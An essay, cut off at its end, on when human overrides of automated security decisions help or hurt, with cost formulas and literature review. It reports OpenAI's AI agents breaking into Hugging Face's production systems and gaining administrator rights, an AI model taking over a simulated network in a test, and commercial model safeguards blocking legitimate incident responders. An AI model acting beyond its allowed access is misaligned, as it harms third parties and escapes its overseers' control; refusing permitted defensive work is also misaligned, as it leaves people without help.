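# Human override of automated security decisions: when it improves outcomes and when it makes them worse

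## What is an automated security decision, and what counts as overriding it?

In an automated security decision, software chooses to allow, block, isolate, patch or configure something on a computer system, and can carry out that choice without a person. A person overrides the decision by reversing, blocking or editing it, or by switching off the automation behind it. Ordinary examples include an office worker retrieving a message from quarantine, or an administrator postponing an update because the sales team has a demonstration that afternoon. In larger organisations, many overrides come from the security operations centre, the team that monitors systems, sorts alerts and responds to intrusions.

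Security specialists disagree about whether overrides make an organisation safer. Some think people mostly interfere with software that is faster and more consistent than they are, while others think software makes mistakes that only someone with local knowledge will catch. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same words for different arrangements, so the terms need careful definition.

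### Four kinds of decision

The most familiar type of automated security decision is filtering. For example, an email filter flags the attachment on an incoming invoice as suspicious and quarantines the message, and the recipient may never learn that it arrived.

Containment means cutting off a machine, an account or a network segment to stop an intrusion from spreading. Someone using a contained laptop suddenly loses their connection to everything in the office.

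Patching means installing updates, often overnight, to close known flaws. Careful vendors use a staged rollout, releasing an update to a few systems first and to the rest only if nothing breaks.

Configuration covers settings and access rules. Microsoft, for instance, supplies ready-made sign-in rules to organisations that use Entra, its identity service. The rules start in a trial state in which they report but do not enforce. Microsoft used to switch them on after at least 45 days, with 28 days' warning, unless an administrator had turned them off. Entradiff's *Managed Policies* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that by August 2026 the company had cut the wait to at least 30 days and the warning to two weeks. Such rules address misconfiguration, which is a setting that leaves a system exposed or broken even though the software works as designed. A badly chosen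 rule can itself be a misconfiguration, for example if it locks out the only administrator.

The time available for these decisions varies widely, from a moment for a filter to a month for an access rule. Slower decisions give a person a better chance to offer useful input in time.

### One containment decision, from sensor to action

Suppose a clerk opens an attachment that steals her password. The email system logs the message, a program on her laptop logs an unfamiliar process, and the identity service logs a sign-in from a country she has never visited. Each event alone is weak evidence of an attack. Microsoft Defender, a suite of security products, handles such cases with a function called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, the software correlates signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts the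 attacker controls, and then acts against them.

In the simplest design, the software computes a score *s* for how strongly the signals point to an attack, and acts whenever *s* reaches a fixed threshold *t*. Lowering *t* produces more false positives (harmless events treated as attacks), while raising it produces more false negatives (attacks treated as harmless). Real products are more complex, and Defender, for example, combines graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models, but the same trade-off applies.

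Microsoft puts its confidence in containment actions at 99% or higher, and by confidence it means precision:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

So at most about one in every hundred containments should hit something harmless. Precision does not measure missed attacks, though. A detector that acted a hundred times, was right 99 times and missed 400 other attacks would still have 99% precision. The figure also comes from Microsoft, which itself classifies the results as true or false positives. The company does run the detectors in an audit mode before broad release and then deploys them in stages, which counts in their favour.

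If the incident meets the threshold, Defender can isolate the clerk's laptop. Isolation blocks most network traffic but keeps the connections the security team needs to investigate. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reported in May 2026 that the feature was in preview for ordinary workstations and that isolation ends automatically after a set time.

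### Where a person can enter

The earliest point at which a person can override the software is approval. An organisation can set Defender to propose a remedy, such as removing a file, and wait for an answer. Under the strictest of these settings, a verdict of either "malicious" or "suspicious" puts the remedy in a queue, according to Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*. Of the two possible answers, only rejection is an override. If nobody answers within seven days, the proposal lapses and the software treats it as rejected, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*. Inaction has the opposite effect with the sign-in rules, where a rule that nobody touches goes live.

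Once the software has acted, a person can reverse the action. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that the security team can release the clerk's laptop from the incident screen, whether or not the time limit has run out.

A person can also edit the rule that produced the decision, though how much they can change depends on the product. Many platforms let customers write their own automatic responses, but Microsoft itself builds and tunes the detectors behind attack disruption.

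Exceptions are the more common tool there. An administrator can exempt named users, groups of devices or network addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft advises against this in *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, saying that exemptions weaken protection against serious attacks. But although it has good reason to favour its own automation, Microsoft tells customers to exempt their emergency accounts from its sign-in rules. Customers keep these accounts for when nobody else can get in.

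Finally, an organisation can switch the system off. To switch off attack disruption, it has to send Microsoft a support request, after which the automatic actions stop but the alerts continue.

Releasing one laptop is different from exempting a department. The person releasing the laptop has ideally looked at the evidence about it, while someone who writes an exemption overrules decisions the software has not yet made, about events nobody has seen, and some of those decisions will be right.

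Software can also undo an automated decision. Microsoft warns that a script that keeps every current employee's account enabled might re-enable a compromised account during an attack. That does not count as an override here, because no person judged the case.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe a person's role in an automated decision. A human is in the loop when the machine needs a person's approval before it acts. A human is on the loop when the machine acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can reverse the action. A human is out of the loop when no person approves or watches individual decisions.

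An older scale is finer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate and how far. The ten levels associated with their paper go back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. They fit the loop vocabulary roughly like this:

| Level | What the computer does | Security example | Human position |
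|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An analyst reads raw logs | Works by hand |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a short list or one suggestion | A tool recommends which laptop to isolate | Works beside the machine |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if a person approves | A file removal waits in a queue | In the loop |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | A sign-in rule goes live after 30 days | Between in and on the loop |
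| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Software isolates a laptop and flags the incident | On the loop, if the person can reverse it |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs only on request or at its own discretion | A filter discards mail and keeps a log | Mostly out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | A filter discards traffic and keeps no record | Out of the loop |

One product can operate at several levels of automation at once. Parasuraman and his co-authors split a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A security team may automate the first two stages but carry out the last itself.

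A weakness of the scale is that it implies a person must give up control as the machine gains it. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, instead treats automation and human control as two separate axes. An airbag is highly automated and allows almost no human control because there is no time for it, while a good camera has plenty of both. Shneiderman also reports that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the levels. Defender's isolation seems to support Shneiderman's view, because the software acts without asking but staff can still see what it did, undo it and exempt machines from it. However, staff can't reverse every consequence afterward. Releasing a laptop restores its connection but doesn't recover an order that a salesperson lost in the meantime. Requiring approval first can also cause irreversible harm, because an attacker may copy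 data while the request sits in a queue.

Writers do not use the loop phrases consistently. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) applies "human-in-the-loop" to systems that carry out defined tasks alone and involve analysts only in exceptional cases. Under the definitions above, such systems have a human on the loop at most. It helps to check which arrangement an author means before accepting a claim about what humans in the loop achieve.

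### By hand, beside the machine, or over it

The top rows of the table matter for reading the evidence. An analyst who searches logs unaided is doing the task by hand, and one who consults a ranked list of alerts before making the decision is working with software. An analyst overrides an automated decision only when the software has already decided and the analyst sets that decision aside.

Whether an override improves the outcome depends on what would have happened if the machine's decision had stood. An experiment in which analysts working by hand missed twice as many attacks as the software would not show that they should never overrule it. People who can overrule a machine do so only in selected cases, perhaps one in a hundred, and what matters is who is right in those cases. Even a mediocre analyst can improve on excellent software if she steps in only when she has information the software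 lacks, such as that the "intruder" is a contractor she hired on Monday. Overriding out of impatience can make the results worse, even when the analyst is brilliant.

### Automated, autonomous and nominally supervised

Security marketers often use "automated" and "autonomous" as synonyms. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently doing a job that a person used to do, a definition that doesn't require intelligence. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reserves "autonomous" for systems that adapt to situations their designers never programmed. A rule that locks an account after ten wrong passwords is automated, while a program that investigates an unfamiliar intrusion and devises its own response might count as autonomous.

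Mayoral-Vilches's main example is XBOW, an AI system that searches for security flaws and reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of such flaws. XBOW's makers called it fully autonomous and said it needed no human input, yet their own security team reviewed its reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches builds a competing product, so he has an interest in disputing the claim, although the detail about the review comes from XBOW's makers. He also holds that any human veto rules out full autonomy. That seems to confuse how a machine reaches a decision with whether a person can stop it. These are separate questions, since the password rule can run for years with nobody watching and a highly adaptive program can wait for approval at every step.

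The opposite exaggeration is to describe people as having control that they mostly lack. Defender's "Semi" settings require approval before the software applies some or all remedies, but Microsoft states that attack disruption can still act under them without manual approval. An administrator who chooses one of these settings might reasonably, but wrongly, believe that a person must approve every automatic containment. To exclude a group of devices from attack disruption, the administrator has to choose "no automated response".

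In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word to describe claims that a human is "in the loop" which make a system sound safe without saying what the human does. They trace part of the problem to the phrase's two meanings. A colleague who keeps you in the loop sends you information without expecting you to act on it, while a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. A person can therefore be in the loop in the first sense and have no influence. They would instead ask practical questions, such as what the person can see, when the person can step in and whether stepping in has any effect.

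A reviewer who can veto a decision may still not properly check it. The reviewer may have four seconds per case, or may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The software may also give no usable reasons. The security analyst Dan Geer uses "interrogatability" to mean the ability to ask an algorithm why it decided as it did and get a meaningful answer. The legal meaning of human oversight is a separate matter, and a system can satisfy a statute even if its reviewer approves everything.

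### Wrong decisions and better outcomes

A useful override is an override of a decision that was wrong, and a harmful override is an override of a decision that was right. For filtering and containment there are four cases:

| Software's decision | What the event was | What the person does | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks it | Harmless (a false positive) | Lets it through | Useful |
| Blocks it | An attack | Lets it through | Harmful |
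| Allows it | An attack (a false negative) | Blocks it | Useful |
| Allows it | Harmless | Blocks it | Harmful |

The labels depend on the facts of the case, not on the person's reasons, so a lucky guess counts as useful. They fit patching and configuration less well, because an update can't be classed as a hostile or harmless event. Installing an update was the wrong decision if it did more damage than the flaw it fixed would have done, but often nobody can establish how much damage the flaw would have done.

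"Better" is also ambiguous. It can mean fewer breaches, less downtime or lower total cost, and an override can improve one of these while worsening another. Suppose Defender isolates the computer that prints a warehouse's shipping labels one afternoon in December, and the manager has it released within ten minutes. Her override reduces downtime, but it increases the risk of a breach if there really was an intruder. Whether it lowers total cost depends on how likely an intruder was, how far the intrusion could have spread and how much the warehouse loses for each hour it is stopped. The manager and the security team may each know only some of that.

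Published figures usually cover only one measure. Microsoft reports that customers on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower settings, and recommends full automation partly on that basis. The figure doesn't measure how many breaches those removals prevented or how often the software removed something a customer needed. Organisations that choose full automation may well also differ from the others in ways unrelated to the setting.

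## Why is human intervention said to make security worse?

The case against overrides rests on five claims:

1. Attacks move faster than people decide.
2. There are too many automated decisions for people to review.
3. Security settings interact, so someone who changes one of them can't foresee all the effects.
4. People make more mistakes than good automation does.
5. Attackers can deceive whoever holds the power to override.

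The broad conclusion is that an organisation is safer if its staff leave the software's decisions alone. Several people who seem to support this are really arguing for a narrower conclusion, that software should not have to wait for a person's approval before it acts.

### Where the argument comes from

Cranor made an early academic version of this argument in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), where she advised designers to keep people out of the loop "whenever possible". She wrote that automated components are generally more accurate and predictable than people and don't get tired or bored. Early anti-virus programs prompted the user to decide what to do about every virus they found. Later ones repaired or quarantined the file automatically, so security no longer depended on an untrained user's guess.

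Cranor uses "human in the loop" for anyone a system relies on for a security task, including an office worker choosing a password, so her advice covers more than overrides. She would remove people only where software is likely to decide better, and lists tasks where it may not, such as judging whether an attachment is suspicious given who sent it and why. Most of her paper is about helping the people who remain. She treats a warning or a policy as a message that someone has to notice, understand, remember and apply, and gives designers a checklist of the points where this can fail.

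In a 2017 column for USENIX, a computing association, Dan Geer asked whether a human in the loop is "a liability or a failsafe". He thought reaction time counted against people, and so did scale, because networked devices already outnumbered human beings and nobody could supervise them all. But he also held that automation increases risk when it replaces capable human judgement, which he calls "sentience", and can reduce risk where there is no such judgement to replace. On that view, a bank with experienced analysts on every shift might be worse off replacing them with automation, while a dental practice with no security staff has no such judgement to lose. Geer added that the more important a decision is, the more vital it is to keep a person in the loop.

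Geer sounded even warier of automation a year later in *A Rubicon*, which makes him an odd source to cite for the claim that people should stop interfering. He wrote that a strategy of repairing failures instantly would mean "no people in the loop, meaning runaway trains". He also said that nobody should trust an algorithm derived from machine learning unless they can examine, on demand, why it made its decisions.

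By March 2026 some executives were much less ambivalent. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reported on panels at RSAC, a security conference. Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, said that a human in the loop is "just too slow" against an attack by AI agents. Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, said that human approval would not work in the long term for large-scale operations, and that her profession relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour. Shaun Khalfan of PayPal said his company had already removed people from some high-confidence uses. DeSouza has a commercial interest because Google sells automated defence, but Smith and Khalfan are customers for such products.

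Other people at the conference disagreed. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx, a software security company, said that many organisations were not mature enough to take on more staff, let alone to put AI in charge. David Boda of Nationwide, a British building society, would not let an AI agent lead his defence today, though he thought that might change.

Randall Degges of Snyk, another security company, proposed a test for when to remove people. A company logs the AI's decisions, has a person say whether they would have made the same ones, and removes the person as agreement approaches 100%. But high agreement doesn't show that the decisions are accurate, because the reviewer and the software may miss the same attacks. And if people make more mistakes than the software, their agreement is a strange standard for judging it.

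### How fast attackers move

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine or account to another machine, or to higher privileges. CrowdStrike, a security company, recorded an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. Both figures appear in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 essay by Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017.

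The 27-second breakout time is a record, so it describes the worst case. The 29 minutes is an average, and a few intruders who took all day would pull it up, so the typical intruder may have been faster. The average also leaves out intruders who never got beyond the first machine, because they have no breakout time. CrowdStrike sells products for catching intruders and has an interest in customers worrying about fast ones.

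Hutchins accepts the figures but disputes the vendors' conclusion that AI now lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. He points out that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that fully automated attacks are decades old. In 2003 the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. The slow part of a ransomware attack comes after the break-in, when a human criminal hunts for passwords and moves from machine to machine. Hutchins thinks criminals could have automated that part with a simple script but haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough.

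He seems less convincing on what AI attackers can do. He cites a test by the AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview, an AI model, took over a simulated company network in only three of ten attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. But two months before his essay, AI agents had broken into the production systems of a real company, Hugging Face. One case doesn't refute his claim that such attacks are rare, but the test now looks like a poor guide to what is possible.

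Hutchins's point about how long defenders take is stronger. The average breakout time is 29 minutes, and in that time the organisation has to notice the alert, check it, declare an incident, agree on a response and carry it out, which he says can take days. Often the security operations centre cannot cut off a machine itself and has to wait while other departments deliberate. If containment takes 30 minutes after the alert, the average attacker still spreads to other machines, even when software sorts the alert in a millisecond.

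For alerts that rarely misfire, such as those for stealing passwords from a computer's memory, Hutchins would therefore have software isolate the machine and lock the account at once. He argues that staff can always reconnect a laptop but can't "un-ransom" a network. Although he regards the talk of machine speed as marketing, he thinks software should act on these alerts without waiting for approval. His argument still allows an analyst to release the laptop afterwards.

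### One weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a system of autonomous AI agents ran the July attack from start to finish and spread into several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. The programmer Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they gained administrator rights across several clusters in under 13 hours. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they entered production systems on Saturday, 11 July, and that their access ended on 13 July.

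Thirteen hours is plenty of time for a person to make a decision, provided that someone is looking. In this case, software raised the alarm. Language models were sorting Hugging Face's security logs, and a combination of several signals exposed the break-in. The disclosure doesn't include the time of the first alert, so it is unclear how much of the weekend was spent detecting the break-in and how much was spent waiting for someone to respond. However, Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that reaching people was part of the problem.

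Once people began responding, they were useful despite the attacker's many thousands of automated actions, although they would have been much slower without AI tools. The company ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the days it would have expected. It had first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker and blocked the requests, so staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

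### From published flaw to attack

Defenders face another deadline when a software flaw becomes public, because attackers try to exploit it before everyone installs the fix. Joe Slowik of Dataminr, a company that sells alerts about emerging threats, said in a talk that attackers can now exploit new flaws within days or even hours, Infosecurity Magazine reported in June 2026. He gave the example of React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites, which attackers were using within hours. He estimated that a security team working without AI might have needed days just to write a report on how to respond.

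React2Shell shows how fast attackers can be, but it doesn't show their median speed. It makes postponing an update for a week look riskier, since attacks may begin the same day, but it doesn't help an administrator predict whether the update itself will break something.

When Slowik called "human-only solutions" doomed to fail, he was comparing people who work by hand with people who work beside software. He expected people to go on making the decisions, and he wasn't discussing what happens when they overrule the software.

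### Too many decisions

Arctic Wolf monitors other companies' systems. According to *cyber alerts skyrocket outside of normal work hours*, its automated triage handled 10% of alerts and saved its staff more than 860,000 manual reviews. If each review had taken five minutes, the total would have been roughly 72,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people. About 51% of alerts came outside business hours. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but it is hard to see how people could approve every decision at this scale.

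But people can overrule a few decisions without looking at every one, as long as they have a way to find those that deserve a look. False positives are much easier to find than false negatives, because a salesperson whose account is wrongly blocked phones the help desk within minutes, while nobody phones when the software wrongly lets an intruder in. The number of decisions therefore does little to stop people from correcting false positives, but it can hide false negatives effectively.

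Automation can also add to analysts' workload. Hutchins describes organisations that switch on every alert their products offer and overwhelm their analysts with false alarms, which gives attackers plenty of time. These analysts are slow because of settings that people chose, and better settings would help whether or not anyone was allowed to override automated decisions.

### Changes with distant effects

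Suppose a technician uses a powerful administrator account to log in remotely and fix an employee's laptop. Windows may keep a hash (a scrambled version) of the technician's password in the laptop's memory. As Hutchins explains, an intruder who already controls the laptop can copy the hash and use it in place of the password to log in elsewhere. A small repair that was reasonable for that laptop, and didn't look dangerous, can therefore give the intruder access to much of the network.

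Geer's general explanation for such cases is that dependence is transitive. If a company depends on a supplier that depends on a data centre, the company depends on the data centre too, even if nobody at the company knows it. Complexity hides these links, so someone who adds a firewall exception for one supplier may not see what else it exposes.

The complexity of modern systems is also a problem for the people who write automated rules. They know less about any particular network than its administrator does, and their rule runs on many networks at once. Geer's conclusion is the opposite of what critics of human intervention would want. He would keep older manual methods, although they are slow, because he says they rarely share a way of failing, while software mechanisms nearly always do. The manual methods might therefore still work if the software fails everywhere. Complexity is a good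 reason to test a change before making it, but it favours software over people only if the software can detect connections that the people can't.

### Mistakes and tricks

Cranor reported a 2006 industry survey in which security managers blamed human error for about 60% of breaches, up from 47% a year earlier. Such figures still circulate widely, but they are weak evidence about overrides. They record what managers believed, and "human error" covers everything from a weak password to a lost laptop. They also don't show whether people make more mistakes than software. Testing that would require giving both the same decisions and checking the answers.

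The argument also depends heavily on the automation being good. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model for finding flaws in code scored 68% on a popular test, but only about 3% after the researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled samples. In another experiment, trivial name changes in a program altered GPT-4's security verdict in about one case in six. Both results concern older models, but a buyer who sees an impressive accuracy figure should still ask what the software was tested on.

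An attacker may find it easier to fool the person who can release a quarantined file or a locked account than to defeat the software. Cranor gives an example from web browsers, in which researchers built malicious sites that made the browser display the padlock for a secure connection when there was none. Even a user who checked for the padlock would have been deceived.

Software can be deceived too. Geer's USENIX column describes experiments in which changes too small for a person to see made a neural network misread an image, and the same changes often worked on other networks. Ghanem notes that such changes affect people only under severe time pressure, and then much less. A trick that gets past a popular detector might work against every organisation that uses it, whereas a caller who talks a help desk into releasing a laptop gains only that laptop.

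### What the conclusion needs

Even if all five claims were true, they wouldn't show that overrides do harm. Fast attacks and large numbers of decisions are reasons not to make software wait for approval. An analyst who reverses an isolation an hour later hasn't delayed it, and one who blocks an attack that the software let through may act late, but otherwise nobody would have blocked it.

The claim that people make more mistakes is about all decisions, so it doesn't show who is right when a person and the software disagree. The broad conclusion depends on harmful overrides outweighing useful ones, either because there are more of them or because each does more damage. Hidden connections and deception are reasons to suspect this, but only if they mislead people more than they mislead software. If harmful overrides do outweigh useful ones, the broad conclusion follows without the claims about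 speed and volume.

The narrow conclusion, that software should usually act first, requires only that the attacker is faster than the approval process and that staff can easily undo a mistaken action. It holds even if the people involved have excellent judgment.

### Rules that miss the context

Edwards, Poole and Stoll sided with the people who have to live with automated rules in *Security Automation Considered Harmful?* (2007). They ranked automation by how rigid it is, from policies fixed in a program's code, to policies that an administrator or user can set, to policies that keep adapting, such as a spam filter that learns. The author of a more rigid policy has to predict more.

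That isn't a problem for some decisions, such as blocking known malicious code, which is right almost everywhere. But many decisions depend on relationships and intentions, which change all the time. Edwards and his co-authors cite a study of an organisation whose staff sometimes left emails unencrypted because the message seemed unimportant or because they didn't want colleagues to think them paranoid. In another study, users of a collaborative writing tool had to assign each other roles that determined who could do what. The roles changed so often that keeping them up to date took more effort than the access control was worth.

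They concede that people might never have worried about seeming paranoid if the encryption had been invisible and automatic.

The rules also reflect the values of whoever wrote them. Canada's second-largest telecommunications company once blocked its subscribers from reaching the website of a telecommunications workers' union. The block worked as the company intended, so more accurate software would not have fixed what was wrong with it from a subscriber's point of view.

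People work around rules that don't fit. Edwards and colleagues predict that if a spam filter permanently deletes messages, many users will turn it off the first time they lose something important. I think this is the most useful part of their case because it changes what overrides should be compared with. Forbidding small overrides, such as rescuing one message, may lead people to switch off the whole filter instead of accepting its decisions.

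Making the software more flexible only partly solves the problem. An adaptive system can still guess wrong, and its users may not know why. The better it usually works, the less practice they have for the hard cases left to them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation". The paper's example of a hard case is a firewall that asks whether a program may contact a string of numbers on a certain port, which hardly anybody could answer sensibly.

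Edwards and his co-authors ran no experiment of their own, and they were writing about ordinary users almost twenty years ago. A security analyst who has the logs is in a better position than a user looking at a firewall message, but may know less than the user about whether a strange file transfer is part of the job. Edwards and his co-authors do support automation for work people couldn't possibly do, such as inspecting network traffic piece by piece, and for known threats, provided there is a way around it for unusual cases.

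### Software that shares its blind spots

Ghanem's objection is newer and more technical. AI models now write programs, defend them and test them for flaws. If the same model or closely related models do all three jobs, the flaws they tend to introduce when writing a program may be ones they tend to miss when defending and testing it. Ghanem calls what the models have in common, such as training data and ancestry, a "shared generative substrate".

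The mathematics comes from older work on software reliability. Suppose a builder sometimes introduces a flaw and a checker sometimes misses it. The share of tasks in which a flaw gets past both is

escape rate = (builder's average flaw rate × checker's average miss rate) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together from task to task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder introduces a flaw in 2% of easy tasks and 18% of hard ones, an average of 10%. The checker misses 10% of the flaws in easy tasks and 50% in hard ones, an average of 30%. Multiplying the averages suggests that 3% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. But the true figure is 0.2% for easy tasks and 9% for hard ones, or 4.6% overall. That is about one and a half times as many, because the builder and the checker fail in the same places.

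Even if people make more mistakes than the software, a human reviewer can still add a lot if her mistakes are different. A second AI model that is more accurate than she is may add little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the software.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems make overlapping mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had AI coding agents write 48 versions of one program using 23 different models. Many versions failed on the same inputs, especially where the instructions were hard or ambiguous. Another group combined five AI-written programs by majority vote and got less than half the improvement that independent failures would have produced. Both papers are preprints and study programs rather than security decisions. Nobody has yet measured whether AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together. Ghanem calls this idea a hypothesis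 and reports no new experiment.

One objection is that people share blind spots too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs that people had written independently failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem accepts this but argues that a person and a model learn in such different ways that their mistakes should overlap less than those of two related models. A reviewer who reads the software's verdict before forming her own may lose this advantage by adopting its mistakes, so Ghanem wants her to record a judgement first.

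The independent check can also be automated. In the experiment with 48 programs, a majority vote among three of them cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Conventional analysis tools, which apply fixed rules instead of learning from examples, can be even better for the flaws they cover, but they can't detect that the instructions themselves were wrong.

Ghanem gives people three responsibilities, none of which involves approving individual actions: deciding what a system should do, answering for the results and being able to stop it. Where an attack is too fast for approval, an accountable person sets limits in advance, and the software acts alone within them as long as others can undo what it does. It might block an address for an hour, with staff checking a sample of such blocks later. It could isolate a production server only if the organisation had tested that it could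 restore the server automatically.

Ghanem accepts the narrow conclusion but rejects the broad one. The power to stop the system matters most when an attacker has fooled or corrupted the model that all the other checks depend on, because a person or a simple device outside the model may be the only check left. Ghanem also suggests comparing how often operators overrule the software with its known error rate. On this view, an operator who never overrules software that is known to make errors isn't reviewing its decisions.

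## When does an override improve the outcome on average?

Suppose software makes 10,000 security decisions in a month and gets 200 of them wrong. If the staff overrule 414 decisions, at least 214 of those overrides must be harmful, because there were only 200 errors to correct. The number of overrides therefore limits how well the staff can have done. To find out whether they helped, the organisation also needs to know which decisions they overruled and how much harm the mistakes on each side caused.

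### Useful overrides against harmful ones

Compared with leaving every decision alone, the average net gain per decision from letting people override is

G = e·h·B − (1 − e)·f·C − D

Here *e* is the software's error rate, *h* is the share of its wrong decisions that people override, and *f* is the share of its right decisions that they override. *B* is the average loss that a useful override avoids, and *C* is the average loss that a harmful override causes. *D* is the average loss from delay per decision, which matters mainly when the software has to wait for a person. Overriding improves the outcome on average if *G* is above zero.

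Suppose 2% of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, and people override 60% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones. They correct 120 of the 200 errors but also overturn 294 of the 9,800 right decisions. Leaving delay aside, overriding improves the outcome on average only if *B* is more than 294 ÷ 120 = 2.45 times *C*. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, these people do more harm than good, even though they are twenty times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

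If a harmful override costs $1,000 and a useful one saves $5,000, overrides save the organisation a net $306,000, or $30.60 per decision. That would make them worthwhile unless every decision has to wait for approval and the average wait costs more than $30.60. If a useful override saves only $1,000, overrides cost the organisation a net $174,000, excluding the cost of delay.

In general, and again without delay, overriding pays when

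B ÷ C > ((1 − e) ÷ e) × (f ÷ h)

The same formula applies to blanket exemptions, for which *h* and *f* are both 100%. With an error rate of 2%, *B* would have to be more than 49 times *C*. An exemption can still make sense where the software performs unusually badly or a mistaken block would be ruinous, but it needs a much stronger reason than releasing one laptop.

### Releasing and blocking have different stakes

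Putting all the decisions into one calculation is usually a mistake. When a person releases something the software blocked, a useful override prevents some lost work, and a harmful one may let an intruder back in. When a person blocks something the software allowed, a useful override may keep an intruder out, and a harmful one causes some lost work.

Take software whose blocks are right 99% of the time, which is what Microsoft claims for its containment actions. Suppose a mistaken block costs $500 in lost work and releasing an intruder costs $50,000 on average. Then *B* is one hundredth of *C*, and overrides break even only if people are 9,900 times as likely to release a harmless machine as a compromised one. A team that released 60% of the harmless machines could release no more than about one in 16,500 of the compromised ones. I doubt any team could show that it releases so few.

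The requirement is easier to meet if the team investigates and cleans the machine before releasing it, because mistakes are then rarer and less harmful. It is also lower if the blocked machine is a hospital's records server and blocking it does as much harm as an intrusion would. In that case, the team has to be only 99 times as likely to release the server when it is harmless as when it isn't.

Now suppose the software allows a million events, 100 of which are attacks. Analysts investigate the unusual ones, blocking ten of the attacks and, by mistake, 100 harmless events. At the same prices, blocking the attacks saves $500,000 and the mistakes cost $50,000. Overrides that add a block can therefore save money even when most of them are wrong, while overrides that remove a block may have to be right nearly every time.

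### Better software leaves less to correct

If the software's error rate in the first example falls from 2% to 0.5%, only 50 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong. People who override at the same rates as before correct 30 of them and overturn about 299 right decisions. Overriding then improves the average outcome only if *B* is more than 9.95 times *C*. The number of harmful overrides has hardly changed, because nearly all the decisions were already right, but there are only a quarter as many errors to fix.

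People could bring the ratio back to 2.45 by becoming more selective, but they would have to cut *f* from 3% to about 0.74%. That may be hard, because the errors that remain after an improvement are probably difficult to spot. If *f* stayed at 3% and *h* fell to 30%, the required ratio would rise to 19.9.

None of this means that nobody should overrule good software. The error rate is an average over all cases, and the person deciding about one case may know something that makes it unusual. If she thinks the decision in front of her is wrong with probability *p*, she should override it when

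p > C ÷ (B + C)

When both kinds of mistake cost the same, the threshold is 50%. An analyst who recognizes the "intruder" as a contractor she hired on Monday may be well over 50% sure that the software is wrong, even if it is right 99.5% of the time. With the $500 and $50,000 costs from the laptop example, the threshold rises to about 99%, so she should phone the contractor before overriding.

Private information helps only if people use it selectively. A reviewer might be wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the software, and override whenever she disagrees. If the software is wrong in 2% of 10,000 decisions, she corrects 180 errors and creates 980. Although her errors are independent of the software's, always following her own opinion replaces its decisions with less accurate ones. Another reviewer overrides only when she has strong evidence, overturning 20% of the wrong decisions and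 0.1% of the right ones. She corrects only 40 errors but creates about ten. If she tended to make the same mistakes as the software, she would correct even fewer.

### Waiting for approval or acting first

With a human in the loop, every real attack continues while the software waits. Suppose the time until an attack does its damage follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 minutes. The share of attacks that finish during a wait of *w* minutes is then

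1 − exp(−w ÷ 30)

A 15-minute wait lets about 39% of real attacks finish. Five minutes lets 15% finish, and an hour lets 86% finish.

The exponential distribution assumes that an attack is equally likely to succeed in any minute, however long it has been going on. Real intrusions go through stages, so the first few minutes may be safer than in the model. The 30-minute mean is also only an illustration. It is close to the average breakout time that CrowdStrike recorded, but an intruder who has broken out may not have done any damage yet.

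If the software acts first, attacks don't have those 15 minutes to continue, but harmless machines stay blocked until someone releases them. Let *p* now be the share of alerts that are real attacks, *L* the loss from a finished attack and *K* the loss from a mistaken block before someone releases the machine. If the reviewer eventually gets every case right, the average loss per alert is 0.39·p·L for waiting and (1 − p)·K for acting first, so the better choice depends heavily on *p*. If a finished attack does 100 times as much damage as a mistaken block, the software should act first once more than about 2.5% of its alerts are real. That share is low, but many detectors would not reach it.

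### Why most alarms can be false

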